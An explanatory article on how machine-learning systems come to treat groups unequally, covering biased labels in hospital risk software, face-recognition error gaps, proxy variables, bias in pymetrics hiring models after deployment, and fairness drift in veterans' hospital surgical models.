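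Real models estimate risk for people with similar characteristics rather than identifying individual violators, so bias in the records also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose groups A and B each include 250 people with irregular incomes, and 20% of these people in each group break the rule. The records show violations by only 12% of them in group A and 6% in group B, so a model calibrated to the records gives them scores of 0.12 and 0.06. If the agency investigates everyone above 0.10, it will investigate all 250 people in group A, 200 of them innocent, and nobody in group B. A calibration test on the records would not detect the problem. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) points out that neither calibration nor equalized odds explicitly forbids a model from preserving bias already in the outcomes.

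### Health spending as a label for illness

The best-documented case comes from American hospitals. Many run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. Outside researchers can usually see only such a product's output, but this team also had its inputs, its label and the patients' medical records.

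The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same scores.

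The software's spending forecasts were close to fair. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But hospitals and insurers spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest other causes, including transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system. Because of this gap, an accurate forecast of costs had to understate how ill Black patients were.

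To test whether the label was responsible, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data and changed only the outcome to predict. They then looked at the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
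| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting its own label, but none was bad at predicting the other labels. A developer who looked only at predictive accuracy would have had little reason to worry about which label to use, yet the choice nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

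The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. It replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which aren't available to any model in advance, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve. That label is also imperfect, because a chronic condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and people who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed illness.

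Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the programme had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the ones that the model trained on chronic conditions predicted to be sickest.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the finding. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, but kept the same inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They ran this trial on stored data and planned to use an improved label in a later version of the product. The trial shows that the bias was easy to reduce, but not how many hospitals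 have since received a corrected tool.

### Samples that leave people out

Even when every label is correct, a model can fail a group that has few members in the training data. Suppose the data contain 900 examples from group A and 100 from group B, and a change to the model lowers the error rate by 1 percentage point in group A but raises it by 8 points in group B. The change removes nine errors and adds eight, so training will keep it, and a test on data with the same mix will show an improvement.

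Face recognition is the standard example. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7% for women with darker skin and was never above 0.8% for men with lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru also found that people with lighter skin made up about 80% of one standard collection of test photographs and 86% of another. A serious failure barely lowers a program's overall accuracy on such a collection. If a program misclassifies 35% of darker-skinned women, who make up 5% of the photographs, and 1% of everybody else, its overall accuracy is still above 97%.

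In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on identifying people from their faces, a different task from guessing their sex. When comparing two photographs, many algorithms wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The gap between Asian and white faces was smaller for algorithms developed in Asia. NIST didn't have the training data, but one would expect this pattern if developers trained on the faces most available to them.

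Official tests in Britain found similar gaps six years later. Police there compare photographs of unknown suspects, from sources such as security cameras and phones, with custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) tested the Cognitec software that performs these searches. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, to search about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers for each combination of sex and three ethnic groups. In about half of the searches, the volunteer's own picture was in the collection. In the others it wasn't, so any match was false.

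The software gives each match a similarity score, and the police choose the threshold above which it reports one. With no threshold, it put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The false positive rates depended heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, white men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
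| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black women was about a hundred times the rate for white women. The exact multiple is unreliable because the rate for white people as a whole was 0.04%, or about one false match in a test of this size.

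The gap is far too large to be due to chance. Lowering the threshold shrinks the ratio between the two groups' false positive rates to about 5 but widens the difference to 57 percentage points. At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it found volunteers at different rates: 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white ones and 87% of Black ones.

A false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect and usually belongs to the same group as the person in the police photograph. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would be falsely matched if each group's share of the photographs matched its share of arrests. It noted that the mix of groups in the photographs can matter more than the algorithm's bias. The algorithm's effect is still considerable. At a threshold of 0.70, Black people would make up about 25% of the top false matches but about 10% of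 the arrests used in the estimate.

The test doesn't show why the software has these gaps. The collection was balanced, so a surplus of Black women in it can't be the reason. A plausible explanation is that Cognitec trained the software on too few photographs of Black women, but the laboratory examined only the results, not the training photographs.

Police chiefs had known of the problem for over a year. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, they learned of it in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order a month later. In laboratory tests, a threshold of 0.85 had lost few matches, but the test photographs were mostly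 sharp and well framed. Photographs from real investigations are often worse, which may be why the higher threshold lost so many matches in use.

The government has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests reports that the new algorithm has settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between groups. This is encouraging, but the benefit depends on the police using those settings, and the old software also had a setting at which the gap in false positives was not significant. The Home Office expected the replacement to enter service in 2026. In November of that year, police inspectors still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators also didn't know that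 a match was only a lead, not evidence.

### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

Removing race and sex from a system's inputs does not always prevent bias, because other inputs can indicate them. The hospital software was biased even though it had no access to race. Loftus and colleagues note that an address often predicts race fairly accurately, and that a person's choice of words can reveal their gender or upbringing.

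Suppose the benefits agency deletes the group column, leaving the model with only one input, whether a claimant has an irregular income. The model must then give all 500 people with irregular incomes the same score, 0.09, the average of the two groups' recorded violation rates of 12% and 6%. Deletion works in this case. Now suppose the model also uses the claimant's district. Of the 250 people with irregular incomes in the north, 225 belong to group A, and in the south 225 of 250 belong to group B. The recorded violation rate is 11.4% in the north and 6.6% in the south. With the threshold at 0.10, the agency investigates everyone with an irregular income in the north, including 180 innocent people from group A and 20 from group B. The real violation rate is 20% in both districts, so the district helps the model predict recorded violations only because it indicates where the inspectors went.

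Deleting the district as well may not help, because many weak proxies can add up to a strong one. If a form records ten details, each true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B, any one of them is only weak evidence of a person's group. But if eight are true of a claimant and two are not, the odds that the claimant belongs to group A are 1.5⁸ / 1.5², or about 11 to 1 (a probability of 92%), assuming that the groups are equally large and the details independent. Real details overlap, so they provide less evidence than this, but a model may use hundreds of them. It doesn't need a separate step to predict anyone's group, because the weights it gives the details have the same effect.

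If a developer deleted every feature related to race, little would remain. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of a parole model that uses the number of previous offences. That number depends on a person's conduct, but also on where police patrol and who pleads guilty in return for a shorter sentence. The developer must either delete useful information or keep biased data. In the lending study by Reich and Vijaykumar, leaving out sensitive variables made predictions worse and still left a gap between the groups.

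Kusner and Loftus propose drawing a causal model, a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. The developer can then ask whether a feature is related to the outcome through something relevant, such as a person's conduct, or through unequal treatment. This is a better question than whether the feature correlates with race, but the data alone can't settle it, because different diagrams can fit the same data. The developer needs experiments or knowledge of the field to choose between them, and people may disagree about the arrows.

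Deletion also makes bias harder to find if the agency keeps no record of anyone's group. The hospital study was possible because the hospital had a record of patients' self-reported race, which the software never used.

### Why the same faults return

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) collects cases of biased systems from courts, policing, health care, welfare and employment. In one, Austria's public employment service scored job seekers on their prospects and gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support. If employers discriminate, such a score can accurately predict who will find work and still direct help away from the people employers turn down.

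The repetition arises partly because competing developers use the same kinds of records. Health insurers have claims, police forces have arrest records and employers have supervisors' ratings, and a new company in any of these fields usually starts with them. Some of these records also reflect the decisions of earlier models.

Developers also use spending as a label because it is convenient. It is already in the claims data, in dollars, for every patient, whereas illness has no single agreed measure. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that predicting costs was a reasonable choice, and that companies, non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies all made it. They describe a Society of Actuaries evaluation that judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted costs. A company that switched to a health label might have scored worse, even though its model would have been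 better at predicting health, which the evaluation didn't measure.

That evaluation shares a weakness with most routine testing. Developers normally set aside part of their data before training and test the model on it afterwards. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its examples, but the test data come from the same source as the training data. If inspectors missed 70% of the violations in group B, those violations are unrecorded in both parts. Likewise, a photograph collection with few dark-skinned women is a poor test of a model trained on a similar collection.

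Wilding and Boffey report that earlier versions of the British police software, available from 2014, were less accurate and had similar problems with bias. A 2021 update increased the number of correct matches sevenfold, but tests the next year still found more false positives for women than for men and differences in performance between racial groups.

Finding such a fault requires a measurement from outside the system's usual records. The hospital researchers used blood tests and blood pressure readings, and the National Physical Laboratory photographed volunteers whose identities it knew. A benefits agency could inspect a random sample of claimants from both groups with equal care, which would show that the true violation rate was 10% in each. These checks cost more than a test on stored data, and their results have to reach somebody who can act on them. The Information Commissioner's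 Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data in Britain, was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. But the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) records that it learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did.

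## What happens when a system is reused for new jobs, places and users

A system can pass a careful, independent test and still treat groups unequally somewhere else, because fairness measures depend on the people being assessed as well as the system. Suppose the call centre's software selects 80% of applicants who have done phone work and 20% of those who haven't, whatever their group. In the city where the company tested it, half of each group has that experience, so the software selects 50% of both group A and group B. The company then opens an office in another city, where 60% of group A's applicants and 30% of group B's have done phone work. There, the same software selects 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of group A and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of group B, so the impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.68.

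Settings differ in more than their applicants. A system that has predictive parity where two groups have equal base rates will lose it where their base rates differ, if its error rates stay the same. A hospital's scanner may produce darker images than the one that supplied the training data. Staff in one office may treat a score as final, while staff in another treat it as a hint. All of these differences except the last are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it processes in use.

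### How pymetrics built and tested its models

The best evidence from hiring concerns pymetrics, whose software screens applicants using 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. The company reuses the same games and method for each new job, but trains a different model by comparing the play of at least 50 current employees with that of other players in its database. The model scores applicants on how closely their play resembles that of the employees.

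In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) stated that it debiases every algorithm before launch and checks it again afterwards, because the applicant pool can affect the results. The company paid for a 2020 audit of its pre-launch debiasing, which Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. Before launch, pymetrics' data scientists ran each model on a reference group, usually of more than 10,000 past players, with equal shares from each racial group and sex. They were not supposed to release a model with an impact ratio below 0.8. The auditors tried to get a biased model through by feeding in manipulated employee data, but the software flagged every biased model. They concluded that pymetrics did what it claimed.

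However, the reference group consisted of people who had applied for other jobs. Wilson and colleagues warned that the test could mislead if these people did not resemble the job's actual applicants. pymetrics told them that it retested models on real applicants after launch and replaced any that failed, but the audit did not cover those later tests.

### Fair on average, unequal job by job

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* examines pymetrics' hiring models after launch, using records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company supplied the records but had no right to veto the findings. On average, its models recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position. The researchers treat the others as rejected, because an average position drew 2,404 applications and a recruiter was unlikely to look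 at anyone the model had not recommended.

Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. The company's researchers had earlier published pooled figures that also passed.

The researchers then tested each position separately. When someone runs hundreds of significance tests, chance alone will make some gaps look real, so they applied a standard correction (Benjamini-Hochberg), which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged. These are the results after the correction:

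| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions that the researchers could test, out of 1,746 in total. Without the correction, the figure would be 136 positions, or 17.6%. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the university, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but in the paper it is the share of their applications.

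Stanford HAI attributes the contrast with the pooled figures to cancellation, as in the earlier example of a firm that favoured men for one job and women for another. Cancellation may be part of the explanation, but dilution is enough to produce the same result. At the 82 positions, the models would have had to recommend 11,513 more applications from Black candidates to match the selection rate of the most selected group, a shortfall of about 29 percentage points. Spread over all applications from Black candidates, the shortfall is about 7 points. The four-fifths rule allows a gap of almost 12 points when the highest selection rate is 58%, so it can miss a severe problem in a quarter of the applications when applied to the pooled figures.

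Pooling similar jobs also hid the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the limit, but 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. Only 2 of 64 sales positions did. An employer therefore can't rely on the vendor's average, or even on the average for its own type of job.

About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Many positions therefore had too few applicants of known race to test, so the researchers expect that they undercounted the affected positions. The missing data could also distort the measured ratios in either direction if people who state their race tend to score differently from those who don't. Many applicants lived outside the United States, so the four-fifths rule serves partly as a common benchmark rather than a legal test. Even under US law, adverse impact can prompt an investigation but doesn't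 by itself prove illegal discrimination. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they could not tell whether the models picked good workers or whether a less discriminatory model would have picked equally good ones.

### Why debiasing may have failed

The study does not test why debiased models still produced these gaps. It points to proxies as a possible cause, in this case habits of play that are more common in some groups than in others. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gave this explanation in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, and called it a guess without causal evidence. One game measures risk tolerance by having players pop balloons, and Bana noted that avoiding risk means something different to someone on the poverty line than to someone who has never missed a meal. Bana also suspected that the employees the models were trained on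 were not very diverse.

Neither explanation is complete, because the test before launch was designed to catch such effects. A proxy that lowered Black players' scores in the reference group would have lowered the impact ratio there as well. The mismatch that the auditors warned about is therefore probably part of the answer. Black applicants to an investment bank may differ from Black players in the reference group in age, education or country, and white applicants may differ from white players in other ways. If a model barely passed, with an impact ratio of 0.82 in the reference group, for example, a slightly different set of applicants could push it below 0.8.

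Checks after launch should have caught these models. The study does not establish how many of them the company later replaced. Harver, which now owns the company, did not respond when Lichtenberg (2026) requested comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

### One vendor for many employers

Reuse also affects individuals, whatever their group. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. An applicant misjudged by one employer's software may then be misjudged in the same way by the next employer's. pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model, so a person who applied to both would have received identical scores. More often, the models differed but gave similar weight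 to the same features of play.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* measures the effect by counting systemic rejections, in which the software recommends a person for none of the positions they applied to. Among people who applied to four positions, 10%, or roughly 3,600 people, were rejected for all of them. Few people applied to ten positions, and 4% of those who did, about 20 people, were rejected for all ten.

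Some people would be rejected everywhere by bad luck even if every decision were independent. If each position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the study, the chance of four rejections in a row would be 0.418⁴, or about 3%. The chance of ten would be about 0.02%. The study's baseline was more exact because it used each position's own rejection rate. The observed rate of being rejected everywhere was above that baseline for every number of applications.

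Agreement between models can produce such an excess without raising the average rejection rate. Suppose nine out of ten models reject the style of play of one tenth of applicants, and the models reject everyone else 36.4% of the time. The average rejection rate is still about 42%. But about 8% of people who applied four times would now be rejected everywhere, and so would 3.5% of those who applied ten times, almost all of them from that tenth. Checking for demographic parity would not reveal this, since that tenth could contain equal shares of every racial group.

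For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large US companies with no single vendor in common. The rate of systemic rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce. This supports the view that the shared vendor caused the excess at pymetrics, but the experimenters had designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so separate employers with good judgment would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. The researchers acknowledge that their lack of data on applicants' quality limits their finding on systemic rejection, although it doesn't affect the one on adverse impact.

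They also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, whether or not they had applied for the corresponding jobs. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models. But people do not apply for every job. When the researchers restricted the simulation to jobs that shared applicants with those a person had actually applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

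### Medical images from another hospital

*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of an imaging system that moves from a children's hospital to a general one. Adults differ from children in anatomy and in how often they have some illnesses, and their images may differ in brightness. An audit at the children's hospital therefore can't establish that the system is fair at the general hospital.

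*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) reports on models trained on one collection of chest X-rays and tested for accuracy and fairness both on that collection and on others from elsewhere. Models that were more accurate on the first collection also tended to be more accurate on the others, but fairness carried over only in some cases. For detecting fluid around the lungs, fairness between age groups in the two settings was almost perfectly correlated (0.98), but there was no consistent relationship across diagnoses and patient groups. A hospital that chooses the model that is fairest on the developer's data may therefore not get the fairest one for its own patients.

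A model moved to a new site can stay accurate overall but become less fair because, as with face recognition, a small group has little effect on the overall figure. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, 90% of the ill patients belong to group A and the rest to group B. At the first hospital, a model misses 10% of illnesses in group A and 12% in group B, or 10.2% overall. At the second, it misses 9% in group A and 19% in group B. The overall rate falls slightly, to 10.0%, but the gap between the groups grows from 2 percentage points to 10.

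The remedy depends on what has changed between the hospitals. If the only difference is that the second has more elderly patients, the developer can give elderly patients more weight in training. Reweighting will not help if the second hospital's scanners make the same illness look different. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) propose statistical tests to tell such cases apart. For example, a test can check whether images from the two hospitals still differ when the patients have the same age and diagnosis. In two medical applications, they found that real shifts could be more complex than researchers often assume. Several things can change at once, so a correction for one of them may fail.

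A hospital that adopts an existing model often can't measure the problem. To compare missed illnesses between groups, it needs experts to diagnose a sample of its own patients independently of the model. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* notes that such labels are expensive and that the adopting hospital most likely won't have them. Without them, it can compare only how often the model flags patients in each group.

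### How people use biased recommendations

The same scores can also lead to different outcomes because people act on them differently. Suppose two offices with similar applicants use the call centre's model, and at each it recommends 50% of group A and 35% of group B. The large office interviews only recommended applicants, so its impact ratio is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths test. The small office has time to read more applications and also interviews a quarter of those the model did not recommend, at the same rate in both groups. It therefore interviews 62.5% of group A and about 51% of group B, so its ratio is 0.82, which passes.

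Companies often present human review as a safeguard against biased software. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this safeguard with 528 online participants in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). For each of several jobs, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. All five had men's names.

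Participants first chose without help and then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had in fact set how often the recommendations favoured white candidates. They based the moderate level of bias on how three real language models ranked similar CVs, and also tested extreme bias and bias in the opposite direction. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager:

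| Type of recommendation | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants choosing more white than non-white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

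Without recommendations, the participants showed no significant racial preference. When the software's recommendations were moderately biased, their choices matched that bias almost exactly, and they showed little resistance even to extreme bias. Even among participants who rated the recommendations as poor, extreme bias against white candidates lowered the chance of choosing mostly white candidates for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points. Neither hiring experience nor measured unconscious bias helped predict who would follow the software.

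The experiment probably exaggerates how passive a professional recruiter would be. Most participants had little or no experience of hiring, and nothing depended on their choices. Because the four main candidates were equally good, following the software did not lower the quality of their choices and was a reasonable way to break a tie. Each participant also saw only three sets of recommendations, two of them biased, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. A recruiter who used the same tool for a year might notice one, although a busy recruiter might stop looking for one.

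Training had at most a modest effect. Before choosing, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Taking the test appeared to shift choices by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so this is weak evidence that such training would help.

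Earlier research is divided on whether people amplify or reduce a system's bias. In the American hospital study, doctors corrected only a little of the bias. How an employer arranges its review may matter as much as the reviewers' attitudes. If recruiters see only the applicants the software recommends, as was probably common among pymetrics' clients, even a recruiter who distrusts the software can't reconsider someone it wrongly rejected.

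## How changes in the population alter fairness without any change to the model

A company's applicants can change even when its software and staff stay the same. People age, illnesses spread, industries decline, and house prices rise faster in some streets than in others. A deployed model is a fixed formula fitted to old records, so it gives the new population scores that suit an earlier one. If the change affects one group more than another, the gap between them can widen or narrow without any change to the model, an effect researchers call fairness drift.

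### Four kinds of change

Suppose a hospital uses a model to find patients who probably have an illness, and doctors follow up everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. Over the years, the sizes of the patient groups can change, and so can the patients' features, the base rates, and the relation between features and illness.

The simplest case is a change in group sizes. If more patients come from group B than before, but the people within each group are much as they were, the rates within each group stay the same. The fairness measures compare these rates, so they don't change either, though the hospital's overall figures can. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives the example of a model that selects 80% of one group and 40% of another. If s is the second group's share of the population, the overall selection rate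 is 0.8 − 0.4s. It falls from 80% to 40% as s goes from 0 to 1, and this 40-point range equals the gap in demographic parity. Without a gap, the overall rate would be the same whatever the mix, so if it moves when only the mix has changed, the model already had a gap.

Features can change while people's health does not. For example, patients may start to phone instead of visiting, which lowers the number of visits in their records. If younger patients switch first, their scores will change first.

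A base rate changes when an illness becomes more or less common in a group. The relation between features and outcome changes when, for example, a new treatment makes a diagnosis much less deadly. The model still gives patients with that diagnosis high scores, but fewer of them die.

These kinds of change overlap. If an illness becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, a cough becomes stronger evidence of it. A change in base rates therefore also changes what a patient's features imply, and a previously calibrated score becomes miscalibrated.

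Schrouff and colleagues set out when a fairness gap carries over to new data, and the conditions depend on the measure. A gap in demographic parity carries over if the distribution of features within each group stays the same. A gap in equalized odds carries over if the distribution of features stays the same among people in the same group with the same true outcome. When a model predicts an illness and that illness becomes more common, the equalized odds condition can still hold, but the demographic parity condition usually fails.

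### When only the base rates change

Asiaee and Aryan work out what happens when only the base rates within groups change. They assume that P(X | Y = y, A = a), the distribution of features X among people with outcome y in group a, stays fixed. In the hospital, a larger share of group A would be ill, but the ill people in the group would have the same symptoms and test results as before, and so would the healthy people.

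A group's true positive rate depends only on the model, the threshold and the features of its ill people. None of these has changed, so the rate is the same as before. The same is true of the false positive rate, with healthy people in place of ill people. Any gap between groups in these rates therefore stays the same size, and a model that satisfied equalized odds before the change still does.

The selection rate does depend on the base rate π. Rearranging the formula used for the call centre shows by how much:

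selection rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR = FPR + π × (TPR − FPR)

If π rises by one point, the selection rate rises by TPR − FPR points. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients in each of two groups. At first 20% of each group are ill, and the model flags 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones in both. Every measure is equal. Then the illness spreads in group A until 40% have it:

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B throughout |
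|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged among these (80%) | 160 | 320 | 160 |
| Healthy | 800 | 600 | 800 |
| Flagged among these (20%) | 160 | 120 | 160 |
| Selection rate | 32% | 44% | 32% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 73% | 50% |

The base rate rose by 20 points and TPR − FPR is 0.6, so the selection rate rose by 12 points. The ratio between the groups' selection rates fell from 1 to 0.73, and predictive parity no longer holds either. An auditor who checked only equalized odds would find no change.

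Calibration fails along with predictive parity. A score of 0.50 for flagged patients would have been correct for both groups at first, but it would now be too low for group A, where 73% of flagged patients are ill. Asiaee and Aryan correct the score by multiplying its odds by the change in the group's odds of illness. In group A, the odds of illness rose from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of 8/3. Multiplying a flagged patient's original odds of 1:1 by 8/3 gives 8:3, or 73%.

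When the base rate π changes in both groups, parity survives only if the changes happen to balance, and nothing ensures that they will in real populations. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model keeps demographic parity only if the change in π, multiplied by (TPR − FPR), is the same in each group. Predictive parity requires the base-rate odds to change by the same factor in both groups, because the odds that a flagged person is ill equal the group's base-rate odds times TPR/FPR.

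Predictive values are most sensitive to changes in the base rate when the outcome is rare. If the base rate in group A had risen from 2% to 4%, the selection rate would have risen only from 21.2% to 22.4%, but the predictive value would have nearly doubled, from 7.5% to 14.3%. A hospital that tracked only how many patients the model flagged would probably not notice the change.

Asiaee and Aryan checked the theory on simulated data. The gap in equalized odds stayed near 3 percentage points however far they moved the base rates, while the gap in demographic parity grew from almost nothing to over 20 points. They also used real records, but resampled them so that only the base rates changed. The experiments confirm the algebra but don't show how often real populations change in this way. Resetting each group's threshold, with base rates estimated without new labels, reduced one simulated gap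 in demographic parity from 10.6 points to 2.0 but raised the gap in equalized odds from 2.9 points to about 15.

A loss of demographic parity isn't necessarily a fault, since group A now has twice as many ill people. But the model now misses 80 ill people in group A, up from 40, which can be a problem even though equalized odds still holds. Asiaee and Aryan warn against using a change in base rates to dismiss fairness concerns that have other causes.

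### Ten years of operations at veterans' hospitals

Detailed evidence on fairness drift comes from hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used records of 1,739,666 operations on about a million patients between 2013 and 2023. They trained three models on the 2013 operations, basing the design on a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons. The models predict whether a patient will die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days, and do not use race as an input. The researchers then applied the unchanged models to operations from every quarter between 2014 and 2023 and compared the results for Black and white patients and for women and men.

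Over that time, women's share of the operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%. The readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%, while deaths stayed near 1% and pneumonia near 2%. All three models became less accurate and less well calibrated, and the readmission model's performance changed the most.

There were already differences between women and men in 2013. Specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged, is 1 minus the false positive rate. It was higher for women by 12.5 points for death, 11.4 for readmission and 9.3 for pneumonia, so men received more false alarms. But the models also missed more of women's complications, with true positive rates 14 points lower for readmission and 18 points lower for pneumonia. Davis and colleagues note that some gaps are to be expected when groups with different base rates share one threshold. They were mainly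 interested in how the gaps changed:

| Gap | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and specificity, by sex | Widened | Widened | Widened |
| Calibration, by sex | Narrowed | No clear trend | Narrowed |
| Accuracy and specificity, by race | No clear trend | No clear trend | Widened |
| Calibration, by race | No clear trend | No clear trend | No clear trend |

The pneumonia model became both fairer and less fair between the sexes, depending on the measure. Its calibration gap narrowed, but only because its predictions got worse for men and stayed about the same for women. Its accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients. The readmission model got worse for both races at about the same pace, so the racial gap stayed about the same despite a large overall decline.

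Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without adjusting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold than usual (p < 0.01) to compensate. The figures for women are less precise because women had about 159,000 of the 1.74 million operations.

### What the updates did

The researchers also ran a second copy of each model and kept it up to date as hospitals are advised to. Software monitored calibration in the whole population and raised an alarm when it deteriorated. A statistical procedure then decided whether to leave the model alone, shift all its scores or rescale them, choosing the mildest option that would help. Over the decade, this procedure adjusted the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

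The updates restored the readmission model's overall accuracy and returned the gaps in accuracy and specificity between the sexes to about their initial size. In the model for death, these gaps still widened, but more slowly. In the pneumonia model, the updates did not measurably change the gaps between the sexes. They improved that model for both Black and white patients, but the gap that had opened between the two groups remained.

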